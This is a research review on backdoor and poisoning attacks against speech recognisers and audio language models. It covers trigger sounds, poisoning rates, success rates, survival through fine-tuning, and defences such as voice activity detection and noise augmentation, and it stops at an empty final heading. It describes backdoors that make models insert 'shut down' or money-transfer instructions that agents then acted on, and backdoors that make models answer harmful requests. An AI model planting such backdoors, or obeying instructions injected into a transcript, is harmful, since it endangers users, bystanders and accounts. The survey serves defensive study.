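Large pretrained models are exposed too, mainly because developers often train them further after downloading them. Most of the attacks above target small classifiers that learn everything from one dataset. Whisper starts from 680,000 hours of varied audio, which accounts for much of its robustness to ordinary noise. In experiments, a few dozen altered clips still affect it if the attacker can get them into the small dataset used for this further training.

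### Why fine-tuning reopens the question

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for example so that it can spell the names of a company's products. It starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them to reduce

average over (x, y) in the new dataset of L( F_θ(x), y )

The original recordings determine the starting weights, but they are not part of this average. If the new dataset has 1,700 clips, poisoning 1% of it means altering 17 clips, whereas 1% of Whisper's original audio would be 6,800 hours. Even if the original data included many car horns, the new dataset may have no examples that contradict a false rule such as writing "shut down" after a car horn.

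Whisper's pretraining did not teach it to write words only for speech, which could have made it less exposed. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran Whisper-large-v3 on 1,168 clips that contained sounds but no voices, and it wrote words for 89.9% of them. It tends to repeat a small set of stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching". *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) quotes a lower rate, 40.3%, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). The rate depends heavily on the clips and on what counts as text. The 2025 study also added sounds to speech and found that their length and position affect how often Whisper invents text. No attacker chose the stock phrases, but they show that a huge and varied training set does not stop Whisper from turning everyday sounds into sentences.

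Zolkepli's tests also show that fine-tuning can change a model greatly without a standard test revealing it, even when no one intends harm. One group of developers had fine-tuned Whisper-large-v2 on Malay. Its word error rate on the English recordings of LibriSpeech improved from 4.5% to 3.5%, but its character error rate on a typical language out of 58 rose from about 10% to 105%.

### A poisoned dataset for a robot

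Bartolini and colleagues imagine a robotics laboratory that wants a vehicle to fetch equipment in response to spoken instructions. The vehicle has to recognise names such as "Franka Emika Panda C", so the laboratory downloads a dataset of robot commands and fine-tunes Whisper on it. An attacker published that dataset and made it good enough to be worth downloading.

To build it, Bartolini and colleagues had seven people record 100 phrases each. They used 560 of the 700 recordings for training and added two noisy copies of each, one with industrial noise and one with the background of an engineering laboratory. They also added a few clips of background noise alone, with an empty transcript. This ordinary noise augmentation brought the training set to 1,700 clips.

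The five triggers were sounds that would be ordinary in such a place: a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift's reversing alarm with two beeps, the same alarm with three, and a hydraulic lift. The shortest lasted less than half a second and the longest two to three seconds. Bartolini and colleagues used between 8 and 12 versions of each sound so that the model could not memorise one waveform. The five phrases were "reboot", "shut down", "turn left", "hey RV, stop" and "move forward and stop". Only "hey RV, stop" was itself a recorded command, but the words in the other phrases appeared in the recorded commands.

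They poisoned a clip by placing the sound before or after the speech and adding the phrase to the correct transcript:

clean pair: speech → correct words

poisoned pair: speech, then horn → correct words plus "shut down"

Here the trigger leaves the speech audible, and the model only has to transcribe the horn in addition to what the speaker said, almost as if the horn were a word in an unfamiliar language. This avoids much of the difficulty of controlling free transcription.

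Bartolini and colleagues tested every sound with every phrase at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, five times each, for a total of 500 fine-tuning runs. In a training set of 1,700 clips, those rates correspond to between 8 and 85 poisoned clips. At ten seconds each, 85 clips would last about 14 minutes.

When the trigger sound came directly before or after speech, the average success rate approached 90% for all five triggers at the highest poisoning rate. Phrase length made no consistent difference, and a four-word command was about as easy to plant as a single word. Four of the sounds worked nearly as well when played alone. The fifth, a hydraulic lift, barely reached 60%, and Bartolini and colleagues suggest this is because it resembled the background noise in the training data. The word error rate on clean speech changed by less than 0.5 percentage points, and in some runs the poisoned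 model was slightly more accurate than the clean one.

These results come from Whisper Tiny, which has 39 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as the large version. All the tests were digital, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone. Bartolini and colleagues do not say whether the test sounds were different recordings from the training sounds, so the backdoor might work less well with another car's horn. The clean test was also easy, since its clips came from the same small collection as the training data, and it could not show whether the model had become worse at transcribing ordinary conversation.

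### Keeping only the speech

All five triggers are sounds other than speech, so voice activity detection is an obvious defence. Bartolini and colleagues put a small detector called Silero VAD in front of Whisper. Their filter works as follows:

1. Turn down the volume of the recording. In early trials, this lowered the detector's scores for other sounds but hardly changed its scores for speech.
2. Cut the recording into chunks of 512 or 1,024 samples, which is 32 or 64 milliseconds.
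3. Have the detector score each chunk for how likely it is to contain speech.
4. Discard the chunks that score below a threshold, join up the rest, restore the volume and pass the result to Whisper.

They tested the filter on five backdoored models, each with its own sound and phrase and a poisoning rate of 2%. It almost completely stopped the attacks that used a finger snap or a hydraulic lift. It did worst with a car horn that followed speech, where the attack's success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. This may be because the detector's score for each chunk also depends on earlier chunks, so a short blast after a long sentence can still pass as speech. Background speech also made the horn and the forklift alarms harder to remove.

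The filter also removes some of the user's words. Whisper's word error rate was 1% without it and as high as 9.5% with the worst settings. Bartolini and colleagues recommend a setting that stops most of the attacks and gives an error rate of 4%. That is accurate enough for many uses, but it is four times as many errors as without the filter, on recordings that were easy to transcribe. The extra computing is less of a problem, since the whole system still ran faster than real time.

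This defence also works unusually well against their attack because the trigger comes before or after the speech. If a horn sounds while someone is talking, a filter that keeps or drops whole chunks of audio can't remove the horn without also removing the words.

### Replacing the whole transcript

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tried to make a system replace the whole transcript, which is harder than adding a phrase to a correct one. The system combined an audio encoder, a small "connector" network, and a language model that writes the answer. The training data was 360 hours of audiobooks. In 5% of the clips, they laid the click of a typewriter over the speech, as loud as the speech itself, and changed the transcript to "This is a malicious sentence."

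A single click could change the system's judgement of a speaker's emotion, age or gender, but not a transcript. Fortier and colleagues explain that a click affects only the model's representation of nearby moments, while a transcript draws on the whole recording. They therefore repeated the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, as if someone were typing. The system then wrote exactly the attacker's sentence for 93.4% of the recordings with the Whisper Medium encoder, and 99.2% with WavLM. Errors on clean speech stayed about as low as before.

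This suggests that steady sounds such as rain, engines and typing make better triggers than a single bang if the attacker wants to replace an entire transcript. It also suggests that the trigger for a long recording has to last as long as the recording. There is other work on full transcription besides *TrojanModel*. *STEP* (2026), which presents a detector for audio backdoors, lists an attack called CuckooAttack that uses a dataset of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, to adapt how it inserts the trigger.

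### Larger models and a person's voice

*You Are the Trigger* compares model sizes most directly, although its trigger is a person's voice rather than a background sound. When Judi Dench speaks, the backdoored Whisper-medium writes "I am hacked" instead of the transcript.

The attacker here controls the fine-tuning itself, which has two phases. In the first, the model learns to transcribe audiobooks and to identify their 251 readers at the same time, by reducing

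transcription loss + 0.3 · speaker identification loss

This makes differences between voices more prominent inside the model. In the second phase, the attacker trains the model on 20 minutes of the target's voice paired with the false transcript, mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people. Only two of those minutes are real recordings, and voice-cloning software generates the rest. The test used only real recordings that the model had not been trained on.

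With this method, the attack succeeded on 90.2% of Dench's recordings for Whisper-medium and 99.5% for Whisper-large. Whisper-large also mistakenly wrote the false transcript for 7.2% of clips from the voices most similar to Dench's, compared with 2.8% for Whisper-medium. The results for Whisper-medium varied so much between training runs that the difference in success rate may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the larger model was safer.

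The same attack on Parakeet, a recogniser from NVIDIA, succeeded 97.0% of the time and raised the model's word error rate by at most 1.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Whisper-medium's accuracy fell more, with its error rate on the English recordings in one multilingual benchmark rising from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful buyer would notice. The experiments in this section do not cover Qwen3-ASR or the commercial services from Google and OpenAI, so it is unclear how the attack would affect them.

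The attack is also less reliable than its main result suggests. With four other actors as targets, average success on Whisper-medium was between 49.9% and 67.7%. The 53.2% average for Dench over a telephone line has a standard deviation of 49.0 points over three training runs, so the backdoor must have almost never worked in one run and nearly always worked in another. An attacker therefore can't expect it to work on about half of telephone calls.

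Two other versions of the attack show what someone might do with control over a transcript. One adds or removes "not" when the target speaks and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. It succeeded only 35.0% of the time and made the model noticeably worse for everyone. The other ends the transcript with an instruction to transfer $5,000, then passes it to an AI agent with access to a simulated bank account. Whisper-medium added the instruction 93.2% of the time. The agents were versions of GPT-4o and Claude that had not been tampered with, and the instruction appeared to them as the user's own words. They made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of the cases in which they received the instruction. Multiplying the two rates gives a transfer for roughly 45% to 77% of the target's recordings.

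### Can a backdoor survive more training?

A developer who downloads a backdoored model will often fine-tune it before use. If that removes the backdoor, the attacker has to reach the last stage of training, or hope that the developer uses the model as it is. The evidence so far is mixed:

| Backdoor | Later training on clean data | Effect of the trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, Whisper-medium | Speeches from a parliament | Success of 0% and 2.3% for two speakers |
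| Voice, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | The same speeches | Success of 45.7% and 19.2% for the same speakers |
| Typewriter clicks, WavLM encoder | New connector and language-model adapters; encoder left unchanged | Success of 0% |
| Siren, HuBERT | 10 hours of speech | Word error rate of 98.4% |
| Siren, HuBERT | At least 80 hours of speech and much longer training | Word error rate below 20% |

*You Are the Trigger* reports that training on clean data removed the backdoor from Whisper, even when the data did not include the target's voice. Clean training worked less well on Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that takes audio as input. Before the training, the attack had succeeded 50.9% and 41.8% of the time for the two speakers, and the training barely affected it for one of them.

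For the typewriter backdoor, Fortier and colleagues kept the poisoned encoder's weights fixed and trained the other parts on clean speech. The false sentence never appeared. This test covered reuse of the encoder alone, and a developer who downloads the whole system would still have the backdoor, at least until further training.

The siren survived because the attack aims at something else. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, assume an attacker who downloads a self-supervised model such as HuBERT or WavLM, alters it and publishes the result. The attacker doesn't know what others will build with it, so there is no point in training it to write a particular phrase. Instead, the altered model learns to give useless output whenever a siren is present. The attacker reduces

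1000 · distance( o(x + siren), v ) + normal training loss on x

where o is the representation in the model's fourth layer and v is a fixed list of ones. The first term pushes every recording with a siren towards the same representation, whatever the person is saying. A recogniser built on top of the model then has very little information about the words. Clean fine-tuning data contains no sirens that would correct this, unless the developer happens to add them as noise. In the typewriter attack, by contrast, the encoder's output probably still contained enough about the original words for newly trained parts to recover them.

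The attack needs about 115 hours of unlabelled speech and no access to the original training data. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the altered HuBERT for nine tasks, and it performed about as well as the original on most of them until the siren played. In transcription, the siren raised its word error rate from 11.4% to 98.4%. An unaltered model's rate was 14.4% with the siren, so the sound itself does little harm. A dog's bark, a flute and an oboe worked about as well as the siren in triggering the attack.

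Yun and colleagues also played the speech and the siren from two loudspeakers, each a metre from a laptop's microphone. The word error rate was 82.7% for the altered model and 24.8% for the unaltered one. Playback weakened the attack, but the altered model was still useless while the siren was on. Most attacks on large models have had much weaker physical tests than this, although these tests took place in one room with recorded speech.

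Real sirens and dogs would set off such a backdoor by accident. To avoid this, Yun and colleagues trained another version to respond only to a beep followed by a bark. That sequence gave a word error rate of 81.9%, while a bark followed by a beep gave 12.5%, about the same as no trigger. The attacker can therefore use everyday sounds and still control when the backdoor activates, but has to play the sounds to activate it.

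Longer fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, but it took at least 80 hours of transcribed speech and roughly 13 times as much training as usual. People download pretrained models largely to avoid needing that much data and training, and someone building a recogniser for a language with little transcribed speech may not have 80 hours. Doubling the attacker's data helped the backdoor survive moderate amounts of fine-tuning, but not the largest amount.

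A backdoor might also spread without anyone copying the compromised model's weights. Zolkepli describes how developers train new recognisers, including some of NVIDIA's, on transcripts that Whisper produced. If that Whisper model had a backdoor triggered by rain, the new model could learn the same behaviour from its false transcripts of rainy recordings. Filters that remove invented text might catch these transcripts, and a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary audio would not be passed on. None of the studies above tested this possibility.

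### Models that answer instead of transcribing

Some newer systems feed speech directly into a language model that answers the speaker. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, attacked three of these: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, like requests for help with fraud or malware. Here the attack succeeds if the model answers a harmful spoken request when the trigger is present, even if it recognizes every word correctly.

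Lin and colleagues wrote 2,000 requests in nine categories of harm, added a trigger to 5% of the training examples, and replaced the refusals in those examples with harmful answers. They also mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations to keep the models useful. The table gives averages for the three models. The last column covers three existing sets of harmful requests.

| Trigger | Answered without trigger (%) | Answered with trigger (%) | Answered with trigger, other request sets (%) |
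|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 0.0 | 100.0 | 98.7–100.0 |
| Emotional tone | 0.7 | 100.0 | 93.7–98.0 |
| Background noise | 0.7 | 88.7 | 90.4–99.0 |
| Accent | 1.1 | 51.1 | 8.0–53.0 |
| Volume | 10.4 | 4.9 | 0.0–6.7 |

With background noise as the trigger, the models answered more than 90% of harmful requests on average across all four sets. They almost always refused without the noise, so it is a real backdoor. The accent results are weaker evidence of a backdoor than they look. On one set, the models answered 53.0% of harmful requests with the accent and 45.3% without it, so most of the apparent success there came from a general loss of safety training.

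Volume did not work at all as a trigger. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models' audio encoders are not very sensitive to loudness. That would make sense, because people record speech at many volumes and the volume carries almost no information about the words. The encoders evidently do keep enough information about background noise for the language model to use, though one might expect them to ignore it for the same reason.

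The noise trigger was also the easiest to remove. Silero VAD, the detector that Bartolini and colleagues used, cut its success rate from 88.7% to 1.3%, while triggers based on changes in speaking rate still worked 83.3% of the time. The detector removes only stretches without speech, so the models had probably learned to rely on noise in the pauses. An attacker who expected this defence could add noise only while someone is speaking, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

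This attack also threatens different people than a backdoored robot does, which endangers whoever is near it. Here, the person asking has to want a harmful answer, and anyone who knows the trigger can get one by playing the right noise. An ordinary user in a noisy kitchen would notice nothing unusual, because the model already answers harmless questions.

### Has it happened outside research?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a backdoored speech recogniser in real use. The known cases of tampering with shared models involve other methods or other kinds of model.

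The largest recent search, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It found five malicious repositories with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of language-model files, and later changed the template that wraps each prompt so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program.

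This shows that people publish malicious models and others download them. It provides little evidence about learned triggers, because a backdoor in the weights adds no program or extra data that a scan could find. A poisoned copy of Whisper has the same size and structure as the original.

The closest speech case is Kokoro, a text-to-speech model. According to Antipov (2026), in *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro*, researchers showed how easily someone could take over the account that publishes it, but there is no record of anyone distributing a tampered version. The account behind a popular recogniser could be taken over in the same way, and a tampered version would reach many people quickly. Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads of Whisper-large-v3 a month. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, warn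 of poisoned datasets and models that make coding agents run an attacker's program, which suggests that security teams now take this kind of attack seriously.

The lack of reported cases may mean that nobody has tried. A criminal who can get a company to install a file has easier options than training a model to react to rain, and most known attacks of this kind use ordinary malware. But a successful attack could go unnoticed. Whisper already transcribes sentences nobody spoke when it hears music or machine noise, so a user who sees "move forward and stop" appear after a car horn would probably think it was an ordinary recognition error.

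## Does training for noise make a recogniser easier or harder to backdoor?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly on a speech recogniser. There are good arguments in both directions. Most of the relevant experiments used image classifiers, and in those, some ways of making a model robust made backdoors much easier to plant, while others almost stopped them from working.

### Two goals in one training run

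Noise-augmented training reduces the average error on speech mixed with sampled noises. An attacker who poisons a share ρ of the clips adds a second goal, so the developer unknowingly minimises

(1 − ρ) · average over honest (x, y) and n of L( F_θ(x + n), y ) + ρ · average over poisoned x and n of L( F_θ(x + δ + n), t )

where δ is the trigger and t is the attacker's label. The noise n appears in both terms because the developer's program adds noise to every clip, poisoned or not.

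Noise robustness and a backdoor conflict only if the model cannot tell whether the trigger δ is present. A large network can usually tell, so it can achieve both by giving the right words in every background except one. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack*, reason similarly that if a model can learn the right labels for augmented recordings, it can also learn a false label for recordings altered in a similar way. Their trigger was 600 samples of padding, less than 0.04 seconds, at the end of a recording. Padding is a routine step in preparing audio, so it would not look suspicious. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on two speaker recognisers, and accuracy on recordings without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point. Ye and colleagues did not test whether augmentation makes such a trigger easier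 to learn.

This is why good accuracy in noise does not show resistance to triggers. An accuracy test measures only the first goal.

The developer's noise can also affect the trigger. When the program adds café noise to a poisoned clip that keeps the attacker's label, the model learns to detect the trigger in noise, just as it learns to detect words in noise. Lan and colleagues' attacker added noise for this purpose, and a developer might do the same by accident. But if the noise is loud enough to bury the trigger, the clip becomes an ordinary mislabelled clip, with no detectable trigger for the model to link to the label. Noise-augmented training should therefore weaken a quiet trigger more than a loud one.

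### Diluting the trigger

Noise-augmented training could also weaken a trigger by supplying correctly labelled clips that contain the same sound. In a hypothetical case with ten equally common command words, an attacker adds rain to 500 clips, 50 of each word, and labels them all "left". The developer adds rain to other clips and keeps their correct labels.

| Honest clips with rain | Share of all rainy clips labelled "left" (%) | Share of rainy "yes" clips labelled "left" (%) |
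|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 55 | 50 |
| 4,500 | 19 | 10 |

With 500 honest clips, 50 of them contain the word "left", so 550 of the 1,000 rainy clips have that label. With 4,500 honest clips, 950 of the 5,000 do. The last column matters more for a model that uses both the word and the rain. With 4,500 honest clips, 450 recordings of "yes" in the rain have the right label and only 50 have the wrong one, so a model that learns these proportions will answer "yes". In this simple case, the attack works as long as the poisoned rainy clips outnumber the honest ones.

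A developer may not have that many correctly labelled clips with rain. Suppose the program adds one noise to each of 22,000 clips, picking at random from 100 recordings, one of which is rain. About 220 clips then contain rain in each pass through the data, fewer than the attacker's 500. A more varied noise library usually improves noise robustness, but it leaves fewer examples of each sound.

Dilution also works only if the model cannot distinguish the attacker's rain from other rain. If the attacker always uses the same recording, the model may learn to recognise it, and then thousands of clips with other rain will not weaken the link between that recording and the false label. Chen and colleagues' TrojanRoom classifiers learned to react to the echo of one room even though their training data included correctly labelled echoes from other rooms.

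The closest evidence for dilution in speech comes from Bartolini and colleagues, who found that the sound of a hydraulic lift worked poorly as a trigger when played alone. They attribute this to its similarity to the background noise in the training data, but they did not repeat the attack without that noise, so this is only a plausible explanation.

If dilution works, it should protect best against backdoors that any rain can trigger. An attacker whose trigger is one particular recording would avoid most of the effect, but would have to play that recording near the device.

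### Does a robust recogniser ignore the background?

A recogniser could be immune to background triggers if its early layers discarded background sound. Let z(x) be the internal representation those layers produce for a recording x, and let δ be the trigger. If z(x + δ) = z(x) for every recording, the later layers receive the same numbers with and without the trigger, so they cannot learn to react to it. Experiments can test how close real recognisers come to this.

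Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Whisper-AT*, tested whether Whisper discards background sound. They kept the model's weights fixed, gave it recordings of 50 kinds of environmental sound, and trained a simple classifier to name each sound from Whisper's internal representation. The classifier was right 87.0% of the time using only the last layer of Whisper's encoder, and 90.2% using a weighted mix of all layers. Had Whisper discarded background sound, accuracy would have been close to the 2% expected from guessing. A weighted mix of layers gave 82.2% for a large HuBERT model and 78.5% for a version of wav2vec 2.0 made for noisy speech. In the other recognisers, deeper layers contained less information about the sounds, but Whisper's deeper layers still contained plenty.

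Whisper was also the most accurate of these recognisers when Gong and colleagues mixed the sounds into speech. Across the 50 sounds, Whisper's word error rate usually rose a lot with those that the classifier could not identify. It also rose with some that the classifier identified easily, perhaps because they overlap heavily with speech. Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper detects the type of noise and uses this to transcribe the speech.

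That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The classifier shows that the information is there, but not that Whisper uses it to transcribe. Some sounds may be easy both to identify and to ignore because they are unlike speech. The recordings in the classification test also contained no speech. Gong and colleagues caution that other recognisers may become robust by discarding noise, and recommend that approach when training data is limited.

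An attacker only needs the model to retain information about background sound. Whisper already has features that distinguish a car horn from a siren, so poisoned fine-tuning only has to connect one of those features to an output. This may partly explain why a few dozen clips were enough in Bartolini and colleagues' attack. But HuBERT, which is much less robust to noise, also keeps most of this information, and Yun and colleagues backdoored it with a siren. The difference between 90% and 82% is too small to suggest that only robust models are vulnerable.

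Some methods train a model to represent clean and noisy speech similarly, as Ahn and colleagues did with HuBERT. This should remove some of the features that a trigger needs, so it might make the model somewhat harder to backdoor as well as more robust to noise. This seems untested, and later fine-tuning on poisoned data could bring the features back.

### Robust image models that learned triggers more easily

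*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that robustness can increase the risk. It studies adversarial training, which protects image classifiers against adversarial examples. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the changed image with the correct label. In noise-augmented training, the changes are random.

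They poisoned 5% of the training images with a small sticker in the corner, using only images of the target class and leaving the labels correct. They then trained one model normally and another adversarially on the same kind of poisoned data. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Dataset and training | Normal accuracy (%) | Accuracy on adversarial examples (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
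|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet, normal | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

Backdoor success rose sharply on all three datasets. It rose from 15.2% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10 even when Weng and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data, and from 31.4% to 95.1% when they put the sticker in a random corner. A different method, which trains a model to give mathematical guarantees against small changes, had a similar effect.

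Weng and colleagues explain this by the features the model relies on. A normally trained classifier uses many faint patterns that help identify an image but can be erased by a tiny change. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the model depends more on large, stable features such as shapes. A sticker is also stable, because the changes allowed in training are too small to remove it, and it indicates the class, because the attacker has placed it only on images of one class. With fewer other features to use, the model relies more on the sticker.

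Another reason may be that adversarial training keeps the model less confident by continually producing images it finds difficult. Rain is hard to plant as a trigger with correct labels because a confident model learns little from it. If the model is less confident, the trigger's weight can grow more. Weng and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, adversarial training should have a much smaller effect when the labels are false, because the model has to learn the trigger to fit them.

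Some of Weng and colleagues' results do not fit a simple trade-off between resisting adversarial examples and resisting backdoors. On MNIST, combining adversarial training with layers that filter out noise inside the network gave 90.6% accuracy on adversarial examples and 20.8% backdoor success, slightly above the 17.2% for normal training. On CIFAR-10, the same layers without adversarial training raised backdoor success to 99.6% and gave no protection against adversarial examples. A trigger that removed the blue from a patch of the image also worked better after adversarial training, although they do not consider it a stable feature.

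The paper's referees accepted the effect but questioned how to describe it. According to the meta-review from NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2020, the main finding is that robust models rely on different features and so pick up triggers that consistently accompany the correct class. This is a narrower claim than that two kinds of security generally conflict. It covers attacks with correct labels, but offers little evidence about the more common attacks in which the attacker changes the labels.

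In the NeurIPS reviews, one referee found the explanation weak because it rested on a single example image, and another wanted results for models with intermediate levels of robustness. A third noted that 5% of CIFAR-10 is half of the target class, which is a lot for an attacker to control. This referee also asked what 5% meant for ImageNet, where each class is only about 0.1% of the data, and whether false labels would give the same result. After Weng and colleagues sent further results, the referee wrote that the trade-off was clearly real but its cause needed more study.

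One defence, which retrains a model to ignore the trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse, also worked better after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of a complicated watermark trigger to 39.3% in a normally trained model and to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. This is not a clean comparison, because the first model was poisoned with false labels and the second with correct ones.

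### Robust image models that resisted triggers

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the missing intermediate levels in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varying the limit on how much the program could change each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. For the sticker trigger on CIFAR-10, backdoor success rose as the limit increased to 12, in line with Weng and colleagues, who used a limit of 8. With a limit of 16, success fell to almost zero, but accuracy on normal images was only about 70%.

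The type of change mattered more than its size. When the program shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their colours, the sticker's success rate fell to about 3% and accuracy stayed at about 84%, presumably because the shifts made the sticker look different from one image to the next. After the same training, a faint picture blended over the whole image still succeeded about 80% of the time, but changing the pixels' colours worked well against it. Combining both types of change reduced the average success of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

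Gao and colleagues also tried random noise, which is the closest thing in these image studies to ordinary noise-augmented training. These are their results for the faint picture, with 5% of the images poisoned:

| Noise added to training images | Normal accuracy (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 98.5 |
| Random, strength 0.05 | 91.7 | 88.8 |
| Random, strength 0.10 | 86.9 | 56.9 |
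| Random, strength 0.15 | 83.3 | 23.4 |
| Random, strength 0.20 | 79.4 | 12.5 |
| Adversarial, limit of 4 | 87.2 | 4.6 |

Random noise weakened the backdoor, which is the best evidence so far that noise training can help. However, it worked only when it was strong enough to lower accuracy by several points, and adversarial noise protected the recogniser far better at about the same accuracy.

It is hard to know how much of this would apply to speech. The picture was faint enough for the noise to hide it, but rain can be as loud as the voice. The noise was also random variation, while speech developers use recordings of real places and choose noise levels that barely change accuracy on clean speech. In Baranger and Maison's tests, noise training even lowered the best spectrogram model's error on clean commands. Noise that interferes so little with recognising the words may not interfere much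 with the trigger either.

Other forms of augmentation show why the details of the method matter. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) compared two popular methods on CIFAR-10. Mixup averages two images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. The trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel patch on images of the target class.

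| Training | Success, all target images poisoned (%) | Success, 10% of target images poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100 | 57 |
| Mixup | 100 | 42 |
| CutMix | 36 | 23 |

Borgnia and colleagues suggest that mixup fails when all the target images carry the patch because it makes the patch fainter but leaves it whole, so the model can still link the patch to the target class. CutMix may cut up the patch or cover it. When all the target images were poisoned, CutMix also raised normal accuracy from 85% to 94%. Without CutMix, every training example of the target class carried the whole patch, so the model relied on the patch instead of learning what the class looks like.

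Adding noise to speech is more like mixup, because the noise covers the trigger without removing it. SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of the spectrogram, is closer to CutMix. It might work against a short click, since it would sometimes remove the click from a poisoned clip. It should do much less against rain that lasts the whole clip, because Xin and colleagues' attack needed only a tenth of a second of rain.

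An attacker who knows which augmentation the developer uses can prepare for it. Borgnia and colleagues tested this with a different type of poisoning that has no trigger and makes the model misclassify one chosen image. Mixup augmentation reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 45%, but only to 72% when the attacker had designed the poisoned images with mixup in mind.

*Active Poisoning* (2024) reports no such protection for backdoored classifiers of brain signals recorded from the scalp, which change over time, as sound does. With 5% of the data poisoned, training with added noise, changes in amplitude or shifts in frequency generally had no significant effect on the attack. One possible reason is that the altered recordings were added to the original poisoned ones, so the model still trained on undisturbed examples of the trigger. Gao and colleagues instead added noise to the poisoned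 images themselves. Speech developers use both methods, and the choice between them may matter a good deal.

The timing of the training may matter as well. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) state that adversarial training on poisoned data does not stop backdoors, which is too strong given Gao and colleagues' results. But they also found a way to use adversarial examples against a backdoor already in place. When they made adversarial examples for a backdoored image model without targeting a particular class, the model assigned most of them to the attacker's class, and its internal representations of them resembled those of images with the trigger. Training the model further on these examples with correct labels therefore weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's class, much as correctly labelled speech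 with rain in the background would for a rain trigger. The developer does not need to know what the trigger is.

A mathematical analysis also gives no reason to expect one answer for all models. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) studied defences against adversarial examples and backdoors that owners plant as watermarks to prove that a model is theirs. They proved that every classification task, as they define it, allows at least one of three things: such a watermark, such a defence, or an attack that fools every model trained with similar resources. They also constructed tasks that allow both a watermark and a defence. Which of the three exist depends on the task and each side's computing power. The proofs do not show which of them speech recognition allows, but they rule out the idea that protection against adversarial examples always excludes backdoors,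 or always allows them.

### What noise training does to adversarial examples in speech

Some speech developers use adversarial training to cope with ordinary noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) added adversarial examples to the training data of an acoustic model. Together with a method in which one model learns from another, this cut the word error rate on a noisy benchmark by 23% relative to the original rate. They did not plant any backdoors, but if the effect Weng and colleagues found in images also exists in speech, a recogniser trained this way would be the most likely place to find it.

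Ordinary noise training has some effect on adversarial examples too. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four types of speech-to-text recogniser on 100 hours of audiobooks. They trained each type in three ways: on the original recordings, with small speed changes, and with speed changes, background noise and echo. They then attacked each model with 300 adversarial examples, using full access to the model to search for a quiet sound that would make it write a chosen sentence. An attack counted as a success only if the model wrote the whole sentence correctly.

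| Recogniser | Word error rate in noise: no augmentation (%) | Word error rate in noise: with noise and echo (%) | Attack success: no augmentation (%) | Attack success: with noise and echo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence, version 1 | 19.5 | 11.5 | 88.3 | 74.0 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, version 2 | 21.1 | 14.4 | 98.3 | 96.0 |
| Based on wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer | 19.9 | 18.9 | 100 | 100 |

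Noise training clearly reduced attack success on one recogniser. The drop for the second version was seven examples out of 300 and could be due to chance, although the attacker also had to add louder noise to fool it. Attack success did not fall on the other two. Training had also done little to improve their accuracy in noise, so it may have had less effect on them overall. Even in the best case, nearly three quarters of the attacks succeeded.

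Pizzi and colleagues recommend noise augmentation as a standard step, and it did no serious harm in their tests. But those tests did not measure resistance to backdoors, because nobody poisoned the training data. Noise training can remove some weaknesses that an attacker would otherwise find in the finished model, but a backdoor is a new weakness that poisoned training adds. Weng and colleagues' image models, for example, became much harder to fool with adversarial examples but also much easier to backdoor.

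### The missing experiment

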